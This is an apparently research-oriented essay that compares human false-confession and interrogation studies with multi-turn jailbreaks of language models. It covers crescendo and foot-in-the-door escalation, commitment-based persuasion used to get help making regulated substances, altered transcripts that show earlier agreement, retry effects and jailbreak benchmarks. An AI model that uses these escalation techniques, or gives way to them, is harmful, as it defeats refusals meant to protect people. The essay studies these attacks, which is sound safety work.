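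Some invented numbers show how this can happen to an innocent man. Suppose he would get 20 years if convicted of murder, and his real chance of conviction without a confession is 10%. If he denies the crime, his expected sentence is two years. The detective tells him that his fingerprints were on the weapon, so he now puts the chance at 95%, which raises the sentence he expects to 19 years. The detective also hints that he would get only five years if the killing was an accident. Confessing now looks much better to him, but even if the hint is true, five years is worse than the two he can really expect if he denies the crime.

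For this calculation, the detective only has to change the suspect's beliefs about the evidence and the sentence. The suspect does not have to feel bound by what he has already said. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents lying in pools of blood. He was accused of attacking them and denied it for several hours, until a detective told him, falsely, that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker. He then broke down and confessed, and it took 18 years to clear his name.

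The milder admission also differs from the small steps in the foot-in-the-door experiments. Displaying a small sign has little consequence, but a suspect who admits to an "accident" has already given the prosecution most of what it needs, even though the step looks small to him. In 1989 five teenagers confessed to taking part in the rape of a jogger in New York's Central Park, and juries later convicted all five. According to Kassin and colleagues, each boy had put the others at the centre of the attack, played down his own part and expected to go home afterwards.

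Kassin and colleagues also see a close parallel between police interrogation and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began in the early 1960s. In the first experiment, 65% of participants obeyed an experimenter who told them to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. In both settings, an authority figure isolates someone and makes steadily larger demands. But Milgram never ran a version in which the experimenter asked for the strongest shock straight away, so his results don't show how much the small increases contributed to obedience.

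### Confessions in the laboratory

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, got students to confess to something they had not done. The experimenter warned each student not to press one key, then had them work on a reaction-time task at a computer, at either a fast or a slow pace. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused the student of having pressed the key. None of them had, and all of them denied it at first. Another student, who was secretly working for the experimenters, said in some sessions that she had seen it happen and in others that she had not. The experimenter then asked for a signed confession.

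Overall, 69% of the students signed, including 94% of those whose false witness spoke up and 48% of those whose witness did not. To see whether the students believed what they had signed, the researchers had someone outside the room casually ask them what had happened. In the fast group with the witness, every student signed, 65% told this person that they had hit the key, and 35% made up details about how. In the slow group without the witness, 35% signed and none of them believed it.

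One accusation, one sentence from a witness and one request to sign were enough, without a series of growing requests. The pace of the task also mattered, presumably because students who had been typing fast were less sure which keys they had pressed.

That uncertainty is a weakness if the experiment is meant to represent police interrogation. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, point out that most real suspects know whether they committed the crime, whereas anyone can hit a key by accident. Since every student was innocent, the method also can't show whether a tactic gets more confessions from the guilty than from the innocent.

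Russano and colleagues therefore designed their own experiment around a deliberate act. They recruited 330 students and paired each with a partner who was working for the researchers. Each pair solved some logic problems together and others alone, and they were told not to discuss the ones they solved alone. In half of the sessions, the partner asked for help with one of these, and a student who gave it broke the rule. An experimenter who did not know whether the partner had asked for help then accused the student of sharing answers. He said that the professor was upset and might treat it as cheating, and he asked the student up to four times to sign an admission.

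He varied two tactics. With some students he minimised the offence, saying for instance that they surely hadn't realised what a big deal it was. He offered others a deal. They could settle the matter by signing and coming back for another session without credit, but if they refused to sign, he would have to call the professor.

| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Ratio |
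|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.50 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 |

Each tactic produced more true confessions and more false ones. With neither tactic, a guilty student was almost eight times as likely to confess as an innocent one, but with both the ratio fell to two. The first ratio is imprecise because each group had only about 37 students, so the 6% of innocent students who confessed with neither tactic were roughly two people. Russano and colleagues also excluded 18 students who had not behaved as the guilty condition required, mostly because they had refused to help the partner. The remaining guilty students had therefore all agreed to one request already, although adding the 18 back did not change the pattern.

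Minimisation made innocent students feel more pressure to sign, even though it sounds kind. They rated the pressure at 5.24 out of 10 with it and 3.45 without it. Guilty students reported about the same pressure either way. Earlier work by Kassin and McNall helps to explain why the tactic works. People who read an interrogation in which the detective blamed the victim expected a lighter sentence than people who read it without those remarks, as if the detective had explicitly promised one.

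Catlin and colleagues (2023) later pooled experiments of this kind. They estimated, as Kassin and colleagues report, that false evidence multiplies the odds of a false confession by 2.88 compared with direct questioning, and that minimisation multiplies them by 2.61. If 10% of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, about 24% would confess with false evidence and about 22% with minimisation. The experiments lasted minutes and nobody faced prison, so they show that the tactics can cause false confessions, but not how often this happens in police stations.

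### Proven false confessions

Drizin and Leo collected 125 American cases in which later evidence had proved a confessor innocent. In some cases the supposed victim turned up alive or the confessor had been somewhere else, and in others the police caught the real culprit or DNA tests ruled the confessor out. Drizin and Leo could establish the length of the interrogation in only 44 cases (Kassin and colleagues give 47). Of those interrogations, 16% lasted less than six hours, 34% between six and 12, 39% between 12 and 24, and 11% more than a day. The mean was 16.3 hours and the median 12. By comparison, more than 90% of routine American interrogations last less than two hours.

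Reid's *Does an interrogation that exceeds 6 hours mean that the resulting confession was coerced?* (2011) notes that interrogation length was missing for nearly two-thirds of Drizin and Leo's sample. Reid teaches interrogation and has an interest in the answer. Drizin and Leo themselves warn that some of the interrogation lengths came from newspapers and that lawyers may count all hours in custody as questioning.

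The figures also don't establish that longer interrogations cause false confessions. Interrogations often stop once the suspect confesses, so an innocent person who holds out for ten hours has a long interrogation because he resisted. And 81% of the cases were murders, which police have more reason to keep pursuing than a minor theft. The gap between two hours and sixteen is probably too wide for these factors to explain fully, but the archive can't show how much each further hour adds to the risk.

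Experiments provide better evidence about the lack of sleep that comes with long interrogations. Frenda and colleagues (2016) used the computer-crash method and randomly assigned some participants to stay awake all night. In the morning, these participants were more likely to sign a false confession than those who had slept.

Barker could count the guests who went home from a workshop, but nobody knows how many innocent suspects go through these interrogations without confessing. A false confession enters the records only if someone later finds proof, so the records over-represent serious crimes and prisoners who have a lawyer willing to reopen the case. People who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and served a short sentence are mostly missing. In the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database with more than 3,600 cases, 13% of those wrongly convicted had confessed. That figure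 does not measure the share of innocent suspects who confess.

The people in the archive are not typical either. Of the 113 confessors whose age Drizin and Leo could find, 63% were under 25, and at least 22% of the whole sample had an intellectual disability. Some critics have worried that a few of the confessors in such collections were guilty. Cassell (1999) questioned the innocence of people in an earlier collection of 60 cases by Leo and Ofshe, which included confessions that were only probably false. Drizin and Leo avoided much of this dispute by including only confessions proven false.

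### After the pressure ends

People who make a compliant false confession want something immediate, such as sleep, a phone call or permission to go home, and they generally retract the confession once the pressure ends. The Central Park teenagers retracted theirs immediately. Their beliefs about the crime had never changed, but clearing their names took 13 years because a confession is hard to undo in court.

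According to Drizin and Leo, internalised false confessions, which the suspect comes to believe, are less common. In 1973 Peter Reilly, aged 18, found his mother dying of knife wounds. After hours of questioning, the police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test, which they presented as infallible. He admitted that the test was giving him doubts. Some hours later he said that it really looked as if he had done it, and then he described a vivid memory of cutting her throat. His view of the evidence changed gradually, and he made the decisive concession when he stopped trusting his own memory.

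Such beliefs vary widely in how long they last. Ofshe and Leo prefer the term "persuaded" confessions, because the belief often fades soon after the interrogation. In the 1970s six people in Iceland confessed to two supposed murders after long interrogations in solitary confinement. Five of them came to distrust their memories and believed in their guilt for between a month and several years. In Nebraska a police psychologist told suspects in a murder case that they had repressed their memories of it. When DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later, two still "remembered" committing the murder.

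The Nebraska theory may have lasted so well because it explained away the main evidence against it. Someone who believes he has repressed a memory won't take its absence as a sign of innocence. Most of the other effects depended on the surroundings that produced them. Communist sympathies rarely lasted after the return home from Korea, and most of Barker's recruits, who were free to leave, did so within two years.

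A language model starting a new conversation resembles a suspect who retracts his confession, but for a different reason. The suspect believed he was innocent throughout, while the model no longer has the text that was affecting it.

### What needs a body and a social world

Much of the pressure on recruits, prisoners and suspects depends on their having a body, a future and other people in their lives. Sunk cost, listed in the table, is what someone has already given up and can't get back. People often treat it as a reason to carry on.

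| Ingredient | In camps and recruitment | In interrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Hunger and illness in the camps, weeks of full days in workshops | Long questioning and loss of sleep |
| Fear | Of dying in the camp or never going home | Of a harsher sentence |
| Dependence | On guards for food, or on the group for company | On the police for rest, a phone call or release |
| Sunk cost | Studies, work and friendships given up to join | Hours of resistance that have achieved nothing |
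| Reputation | A signed petition, or newcomers one has taught | Shame at the accusation, which excuses soften |
| Price of leaving | Loss of home, friends and purpose | No way out, as far as the suspect can see, except to confess |

A language model in a conversation has no real counterpart to these. By the fortieth turn it has more text to process, but it isn't short of sleep and won't lose friends by refusing.

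No field study has removed only the gradual steps, so it is difficult to say how much they achieve in people without this support. The indirect evidence suggests that they achieve fairly little. Kassin and Kiechel obtained false confessions from most of their students without any escalation, so small steps aren't necessary. The workshops Barker studied combined many small steps with flattery and constant company, yet about nine guests in ten walked away because they could. In Korea, where the prisoners couldn't leave and might starve, small steps accompanied a good deal of compliance but little lasting belief. The average effect in foot-in-the-door experiments is also modest. It therefore seems likely that the other ingredients account for most of the influence in cults and police stations.

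Small steps may matter in cult recruitment and police interrogation mainly because they expose people to isolation and fatigue and give them more to lose by leaving. A cult's guest who agrees to stay a third week has already spent two weeks away from friends who might have talked her out of it, and she now has more to give up if she leaves. A suspect who agrees to keep talking gets more tired. When a model agrees to a small request, the only result is a longer transcript. If small steps still change a model's behavior a lot, the explanation probably lies in how models use the text in their context, and the history of cults will be of limited help in finding it.

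Some other tactics, however, such as false evidence and minimisation, work through words alone, and the same words can appear in a model's context. A model could even be more vulnerable to them than a person. An innocent suspect can check the detective's story against his own memory, and he seems most likely to believe the story once he no longer trusts that memory. A model has only the transcript. If someone has altered it to show that the model agreed earlier, the model can judge whether that seems likely, but it can't remember having refused.

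## Explanations of why pressure in a conversation works on models

Researchers have proposed four explanations of how a transcript alone can get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. The model may imitate people, who often agree to a further request after agreeing to an earlier one. It may treat the earlier turns as evidence about the character whose lines it is writing. It may not recognise a harmful request that is split into harmless-looking pieces. Its opening instructions may also lose influence as the conversation grows. The null explanation is that the earlier turns have no effect and a longer conversation only gives the user more tries.

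More than one of these may be at work in the same conversation. They still make different predictions, so experiments can partly separate them.

### Imitation of human compliance

Meincke and colleagues' best guess is that models pick up social habits, such as keeping one's word, from human writing and that human raters reinforce them. A model would thus learn that people who agree once tend to agree again. When a transcript later shows the assistant granting a small request, the model writes what a cooperative person would probably do next.

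If models respond to pressure because they imitate people, earlier agreement is only one of many social cues that should influence them. Meincke and colleagues tested six others, including authority and shared identity, and all six raised compliance. In their published examples, each appeal fits into a single message, so there are no small steps for the model to miss and its instructions have no time to lose influence. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them, but persuasion still had an effect when they were allowed to reason. These results support imitation as an explanation of persuasion in general, although earlier agreement could still work in some other way.

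Models learn from what people write about agreement, which isn't a fair sample of what people do. Novels and sales manuals may make people look more consistent than they were in the foot-in-the-door experiments, where the average effect was small. A model that imitates human writing could therefore be easier to lead than a human. This explanation is hard to refute, because almost any difference between models and people could be attributed to a quirk of the text.

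### Inference from context

Marks and colleagues treat the assistant as a character in a story, whose earlier lines are evidence of what it is like. If the assistant has just granted a doubtful request, it is probably the kind of character that grants them, so the model makes the next reply fit. The strings of near gibberish that defeat refusals may work partly in this way. Researchers found these strings by searching for text that made the reply open with agreement. Marks and colleagues suggest that after such an opening, the model infers that the assistant is complying, so it continues the reply accordingly.

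An act can imply different things about a character depending on the circumstances. In experiments that Marks and colleagues describe, a model trained to put security flaws into code later expressed a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training examples included a user who had asked for the flaws, presumably because writing bad code on request only shows that the assistant follows instructions. If models reason similarly within a conversation, agreeing to an earlier request should influence a model's later behavior less when it had a respectable reason to agree. However, Marks and colleagues developed their account mainly to explain training, and they are unsure how complete it is.

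*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which each example in the context is evidence for one persona over another. It predicts that behaviour will change slowly at first and then suddenly as examples accumulate. The small, openly available language models tested in the paper followed this pattern closely.

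### Missed recognition

In an escalating conversation, the user may never state the whole request. Each turn asks for a little more about something in the previous reply, and the last turn may be a few innocent words that make sense only in context. Mark Russinovich and colleagues described this pattern, called crescendo, in 2024 and suggested that it works because no single turn looks harmful enough to trigger a refusal. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) report some support for this explanation in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. In two versions of a small model, the internal representation of the same final answer registered as less harmful when more of the earlier conversation came before it.

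On this account, the model is as ready to refuse as it was at the start, but nothing has prompted it to. It should refuse as soon as the user spells out the whole request, even late in a long conversation. In the persuasion experiment, the final request was explicit and the same in both groups, so failure to recognise it is unlikely to explain the result, unless the milder request before it made it seem milder too, as social judgement theory might suggest.

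### Fading instructions

Developers often begin the context with a system prompt, a set of instructions that describes the model's role. As the model computes each new word, a mechanism called attention gives some parts of the context more weight than others. In 2024 Li and colleagues found that models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the system prompt loses influence as the text after it grows.

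If the influence of instructions fades during a conversation, repeating them should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* with models playing students. Repeating the instructions reduced drift by 35–38% but didn't eliminate it. The remaining drift is weak evidence against fading, because each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply.

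Fading is less convincing as an explanation of why refusals fail. Refusals come from post-training, and the models Lu and colleagues tested mostly refused even with nothing else in the context, so there was no instruction to fade. Leins and colleagues also cite work by Yan and colleagues in which models that lost track of a user's instructions eventually returned to their default behaviour. A chat model's default is an assistant that refuses, so if a conversation opened with instructions to misbehave, fading might bring the refusals back.

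Supporters could reply that a long context also outweighs what the model learned in post-training. But length alone doesn't push behaviour in any particular direction, so something else, such as inference from what the context contains, would have to explain why the model becomes more compliant.

### More turns, more tries

Chat systems usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Suppose it grants a request 5% of the time, regardless of what came before. Someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. If a study counts a conversation as a success when any turn succeeds, this would look like an effect of pressure. The risk of this error is greater when the attacker can also take back a failed turn, which Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed up to ten times in their automated attacks.

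Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested how stable refusals are by taking requests that six models had refused, leaving out the most harmful category, and sending each request four more times in new conversations. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of these requests drew a mixture of refusals and other replies, so repetition alone can overcome some refusals. These figures probably understate how many, because they leave out requests that the model answered on all four retries, and a persistent user could try more than four times.

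A fair test of the null explanation would compare one conversation of twenty attempts with twenty new conversations of one attempt each. The persuasion experiment avoids the problem of repeated attempts by making the final request only once in each conversation.

### What the explanations predict

| Question | Imitation | Inference | Missed recognition | Fading instructions | More tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
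| Does it matter who wrote the earlier turns? | Yes, the assistant must have agreed | Yes, its own turns reveal most about it | No, only the content matters | No | No |
| Does their order matter? | Yes, small requests must come first | Little, as the evidence is the same | Yes, a sudden jump would stand out | No | No |
| Do long harmless conversations suffice? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does calling an answer "yours" matter? | Yes | Yes, it shows whose view the answer is | No | No | No |
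| Does a fresh conversation restore the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | There is nothing to restore |
| Does one long conversation beat as many fresh tries? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These predictions apply to the simplest form of each explanation. Order could matter under the inference explanation, for example, if a steady escalation in the requests is itself evidence of what kind of conversation this is.

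Here, "who wrote the earlier turns" means the writer named in the transcript, since the model has no other record. Jordan describes the earlier agreement in the persuasion experiment as scripted, yet it still had a large effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues put whole conversations into a single user message, so that no reply appeared as the assistant's, and this barely changed how the model represented the final answer. That result favours the missed recognition explanation, though it comes from only five conversations.

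A test with factual questions suggests the opposite. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a small Google model which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, with its first answer either visible or hidden, and in most cases added advice from a supposed second model. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, showing it made almost no difference (33.2% visible, 31.3% hidden). Seeing the first answer therefore made the model less likely to change only when that answer was presented as its own.

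The imitation and inference explanations both predict this result, while the missed recognition and fading explanations do not. But the questions contained nothing harmful to refuse, so the result shows that such labels can matter without showing that they matter in an escalating conversation.

Jordan's main experiment is evidence against the idea that any friendly exchange softens a model. Nine models had to name, as an opinion, one institution of a given kind that deserved a certain criticism. All nine complied less often when a harmless factual question on the same topic came first, by about 18 percentage points on average. A single question is too short to test fading. Inference could explain the drop if a factual answer suggests an assistant that sticks to facts, although someone who favored that explanation would not have had to predict the drop.

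### Whether imitation and inference are rivals

Imitation mainly explains where a pattern of behaviour came from, and inference explains how a model applies such patterns in a particular conversation. A model could imitate people by inferring from an earlier yes that the assistant is an agreeable character, then drawing on human writing for what agreeable characters do.

Inference also explains cases that have nothing to do with human compliance. In one task, Bigelow and colleagues swapped the meanings of the labels for good, bad and neutral financial news, and models had to learn the new meanings from examples. A human habit of agreeing would not help with that. If models continue arbitrary patterns as readily as they continue agreement, the social meaning of an earlier yes may add very little to its effect.

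The two explanations lead to opposite predictions in some cases, such as the door-in-the-face technique. In the original experiment on people, first refusing a large request raised agreement to a smaller one from 16.7% to 50.0%. A model that imitates people should also comply more after refusing, but a model that treats the refusal as evidence that the assistant tends to refuse should comply less.

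Jordan tried this on the same nine models. The large request was to rank every institution of the kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. After refusing it, Claude Opus 5 granted the smaller request 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Three other Claude models also complied more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 also complied less often, and two models showed no clear change. The developers presumably trained their models on much the same kinds of human writing, so these differences more likely come from post-training.

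Jordan suggests that a model continues the position it took in its own refusal. An assistant that has declined to call a ranking objectively correct can still give an opinion without contradicting itself. This inference is subtler because it depends on the wording of the refusal as well as the fact of it. It fits the finding that, on all nine models, a smaller request succeeded more often after the model had refused a larger version of it than after a refusal on an unrelated topic. But Jordan devised the explanation after seeing how the models behaved, and because it allows for both a rise and a fall, it needs to specify beforehand which refusals will lead to each.

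The rise may also depend on the kind of request. The models had declined these questions mostly because they couldn't know the answer, and rarely because of harm. On refused requests from public test sets, most of which asked for something usable such as instructions or code, starting with a larger request did not reliably help on any model.

### Which answers would point to a human-like process

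A human-like process would be more likely if the effect depended on who performed the earlier act, with every other word unchanged. It would also be more likely if small requests had to come before large ones, or if the effect weakened under the same conditions as in people, such as when someone had paid for the first act. It would be less likely if the user's words worked as well as the assistant's, if shuffled turns worked as well as ordered ones, or if long harmless conversations were enough to produce the effect. If fresh attempts worked just as well, there would be no effect of pressure to explain.

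Evidence that a model infers what it is like from its own earlier replies would not by itself count against a human-like process. If Bem's self-perception theory is right, people make the same kind of inference when they judge their own attitudes from their past behavior. The two processes would then serve the same function, even if their underlying steps differ.

Unlike a person, a model can start a new conversation unaffected by earlier pressure, but this difference explains little about how the pressure works. Someone who lost all memory of a salesman's visit would also start again from the beginning, and this wouldn't show how the salesman had persuaded him.

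A commitment effect would mean that the assistant's earlier compliance influences the model beyond what the model infers from it about the assistant's character. To look for one, an experimenter could give some conversations a transcript in which the assistant grants a request, and others a reliable description of the assistant as one that grants such requests. If the two were equally informative about the assistant's character but the transcript had more effect, the difference would be hard to explain by inference alone. The experimenter would also have to rule out that the model was simply copying the finished answer in the transcript.

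## Experiments with escalating requests to models

Meincke and colleagues designed their persuasion experiment much as a social psychologist would, making the same objectionable request with and without a persuasive element and counting how often models complied. They always asked for help making one of six regulated substances, each from a different category, which they chose from official American lists. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

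The persuasive elements came from seven principles in Cialdini's book *Influence*. For each principle, the researchers wrote a version of the request that used it and a control version that did not, aiming to keep length, tone and context similar. With three models and six substances, this gave 252 combinations, and they ran each one 500 times for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another language model rated every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

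Overall, the models complied 35.3% of the time with the control versions and 51.3% of the time with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What it appeals to | Control | With the principle | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier act | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | Shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | Respect for experts | 25% | 35% | 10 |
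| Scarcity | Limited availability | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise and friendliness | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment raised compliance by 36 points, while the other six principles raised it by 12 points on average. The increase from commitment is several times the average foot-in-the-door effect in people. In 28,000 earlier conversations with GPT-4o mini, the researchers saw a larger overall rise, from 33.4% to 72.1%, though with milder requests.

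The researchers ran a pilot and kept only substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the control figure of 47% doesn't mean that models grant nearly half of all such requests. This selection makes an effect easier to detect, but the results cover only requests of this kind. Escalation might have no effect on a request that a model refuses every time. All three models are also among the smaller ones in their families.

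Compliance in the control conditions, which used no persuasion principle, ranged from 19% in the control for liking to 57% in the control for social proof. This 38-point gap came only from the wording and setting of the request, and it is slightly larger than the effect of commitment. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles.

### Separating the agreement from the example

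Commitment had the largest effect, at 36 points, but the weakest control. Only the persuasive version included an earlier exchange, in which the assistant answered an easier request. The effect could therefore come from the assistant's agreement to that request, from the worked example in its answer, or just from having a friendly exchange first.

The test of reciprocity offers some evidence on this. In its published example, the user supplies instructions for the easier substance in both versions, which differ only in how much trouble the user claims to have taken. The model has a worked example in its context, but the assistant did not write it and has not agreed to anything. Compliance was 24% in one version and 31% in the other, both well below the 47% for the bare request, so having a similar answer in the context is apparently not enough to raise compliance.

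Meincke and colleagues did not design the two tests for this comparison, and a user who gives such instructions may look more suspicious than one who simply asks. Still, the comparison suggests that the effect of commitment depends on a record of the assistant answering. That record could matter because it commits the assistant to answering again or because it is a pattern for the assistant to continue.

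To separate these, an experimenter would have to vary the agreement and the answer independently and end every conversation with the same request.

| What comes before the final request | Does the assistant agree? | Is there a finished answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A harmless exchange of the same length | No | No |
| The assistant agrees to the easier request, but the user changes the subject | Yes | No |
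| A different assistant answers the easier request | No | Yes |
| The assistant answers the easier request | Yes | Yes |

The published example of the commitment test compares only the first row with the last. If commitment produces the effect, an agreement with no answer should raise compliance, and another assistant's answer should not. If models mainly continue examples, the opposite should happen. The agreement with no answer copies the group in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment that agreed to answer questions but was never asked them, so it would also allow a direct comparison with people.

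A rise in compliance after a bare agreement would rule out simple copying as the explanation. It would not prove that models feel bound by their word, because agreeing is also evidence of what kind of assistant this is. The harmless exchange tests whether any friendly conversation would raise compliance. Jordan's experiment suggests that it wouldn't, since a harmless question lowered compliance there, although those requests asked for opinions. The label on the other assistant's answer could well matter, because models hold on to an answer more firmly when it appears as their own.

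### The same content in one message or several

An escalating conversation contains more text than a direct request, and the text arrives in stages. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) kept the text constant to test the effect of the stages. They disguised harmful requests and sent each one to a model twice, once as a single message and once in pieces, one at a time. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all now old, and labelled the replies by hand.

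The attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent in one message and 24.1% of the time when split across several turns. If taking turns were enough to wear down a model's refusals, the difference should have been larger, because the model also replied between the pieces, and most of those replies were presumably cooperative. But the pieces did not grow more serious from one turn to the next, so the experiment did not test escalation.

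The results differed greatly between models. Of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only as a single message. Of those that succeeded on GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none worked only over several turns. GPT-3.5 understood just 25.0% of the disguised requests when they came in a single message and 16.7% when they were spread over several turns. A model that doesn't understand a request gives a harmless answer without having resisted the attack. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the attacks that a model had understood, the success rate rose to 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for attacks over several turns.

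Part of the difference between formats may be luck, because the researchers ran each version only once. Suppose a model grants every request 20% of the time in either format. If each request were tried once in each format, 36% would succeed at least once, and nearly nine in ten of those would succeed in only one format. Real requests vary in difficulty, which makes the two runs more alike, but some would still succeed in only one format even if the format made no difference. Luck is less likely to explain a strong lean toward one format, as with Claude 3 Opus. However, the study covered only 382 requests across all eight models, and the percentages for Claude 3 Opus could reflect as few as five requests leaning one way and one leaning the other.

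Bullwinkel and colleagues made a similar comparison with conversations that did escalate. When they put a whole successful conversation into a single user message, the attack generally still worked. This method has little practical use, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies as well. They conclude that models do not seem to give the assistant's earlier messages more weight than the same text from a user. For that small model, the attack required neither separate turns nor earlier agreement from the assistant itself.

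This seems to conflict with the low compliance in the reciprocity test, where an example from the user did not help. The two results may be compatible, because the single message from Bullwinkel and colleagues contained a full record of questions and cooperative answers, whereas the user in the reciprocity test supplied only instructions. Perhaps models respond to a record of someone answering, wherever it appears in the context. But the experiments used different models and requests, so the discrepancy could have other causes.

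The order of the content may matter even if delivering it over several turns matters little. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, found that models complied less often when the researchers reordered or shortened the earlier conversation and left the final request unchanged. The effect of shortening fits almost any explanation, since it removes examples, evidence and context together. The effect of reordering is more informative, because a model that only added up the evidence in its context should reach much the same result in any order. It supports explanations in which small requests have to come before large ones, or in which a sudden jump makes a harmful request easier to recognise. But reordering also makes the conversation less coherent, which may itself explain the lower compliance.

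Length is harder to separate from escalation, because a conversation that builds up carefully also tends to be long. In *SoK*, a review of 45 methods for attacking models over several turns, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) point out that existing studies rarely separate the two. In their own controlled comparisons, success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the steps than on matched increases in the length of the context or the number of queries. This is evidence that escalation does more than lengthen the conversation or give the attacker more tries.

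### Escalation and the number of tries

Extra tries alone can greatly increase how often scripted conversations succeed. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, ran collections of these conversations against five models, keeping the user's messages the same each time, and recorded how many succeeded at least once in one, five or ten runs. With one older collection, success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 38.3% in one run to 78.1% within five and 89.0% within ten. With the same collection, success on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 7.9% in one run to 33.7% within ten.

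A study that allowed ten tries for an escalating method but only one for a direct request could therefore report an advantage of 25 to 50 points even if escalation had no effect. If every conversation in that collection had the same 38.3% chance of success on each Gemini run, about 99% would have succeeded within ten runs. Fewer did, so some conversations must fail much more reliably than others.

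Song and colleagues compared conversations of two to six turns with single messages that had the same aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In one of the categories where single messages had done worst, six-turn conversations did 44.8 points better. This is weaker evidence for escalation than it appears, because different programs wrote the two sets of prompts and the researchers had kept only the conversations that had already worked well on test models. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-message results also exaggerates the contrast, since some of those results would have been low by chance.

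*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published methods of attacking a model over several turns, using 159 harmful requests and four models. Each method first ran much as its inventors intended, with up to 50 exchanges per request. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers then held every method to the same limits. They allowed ten exchanges per request and at most three retries of any turn, and did not let a method start again after failing.

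They also checked who decides what counts as a success. Each method comes with its own automated judge, and some judges are far more lenient than others. For a stricter count, Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Method | Many tries, own judge | Few tries, own judge | Many tries, three judges | Few tries, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
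| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

With generous limits and each method scored by its own judge, the methods' success rates appear to range from 24% to 81%. With few tries and strict judging, the rates range from 8% to 25% on one model, and the method that had looked weakest ranks second there and first on the other three models.

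Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door method, which both build up gradually, became little less successful when the number of tries fell. Across all four models, Crescendo's success rate changed by between −3.2 and +5.0 points, and the foot-in-the-door method's fell by no more than 7.5. The other three methods lost between 12 and 36 points. They depend more on starting over when a conversation goes badly, or on going back several steps. So the gradual methods' success doesn't seem to come mainly from a large number of tries.

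The foot-in-the-door method's success rate fell from between 71% and 93%, depending on the model, to between 12% and 25% when three judges had to agree. In most of the conversations first counted as successes, at least one other judge found that the model had not really fulfilled the original request. The method is named after a technique that works on people, but the name is not evidence that it works in the same way on models, and the stricter figures suggest that models often comply only in part. Partial compliance may still interest psychologists, but the published success rates don't measure it.

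Automated judges are a weak point in most of this research. When Song and colleagues used two of them to rate the same conversations with one small model, the success rate was 83.3% according to one judge and 26.6% according to the other. Human raters who checked a sample agreed with the first judge 77% of the time and with the second 13% of the time, but the first had also marked 60% of the harmless answers as harmful. Because the measurement is this uncertain, differences of a few points between methods mean little.

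Zhang and colleagues mainly compare the gradual methods with other multi-turn attacks, not with a plain request repeated equally often, so their results can't show how much escalation adds beyond persistence. The commitment test separates the two better because it allows only one try at the final request. Its results and the matched comparisons in *SoK* make it unlikely that extra tries fully explain why escalation works, though extra tries probably do inflate many of the published success rates for escalating attacks.

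### What happens inside the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for the cause in the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. For each word or piece of a word, the model they used (Llama 3 8B) produces a list of 4,096 numbers that represents it in context. If harmful and harmless content tend to produce different lists, a simple program called a probe can learn to tell them apart.

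The researchers trained their probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each consisting of one request and one answer. The probes classified new examples of the same type correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers then took the final answers from five escalating conversations that had succeeded, and passed each answer through the model several times, varying how much of the preceding conversation they included. Because the answer's wording stayed the same, any change in how the model represented it had to come from the context.

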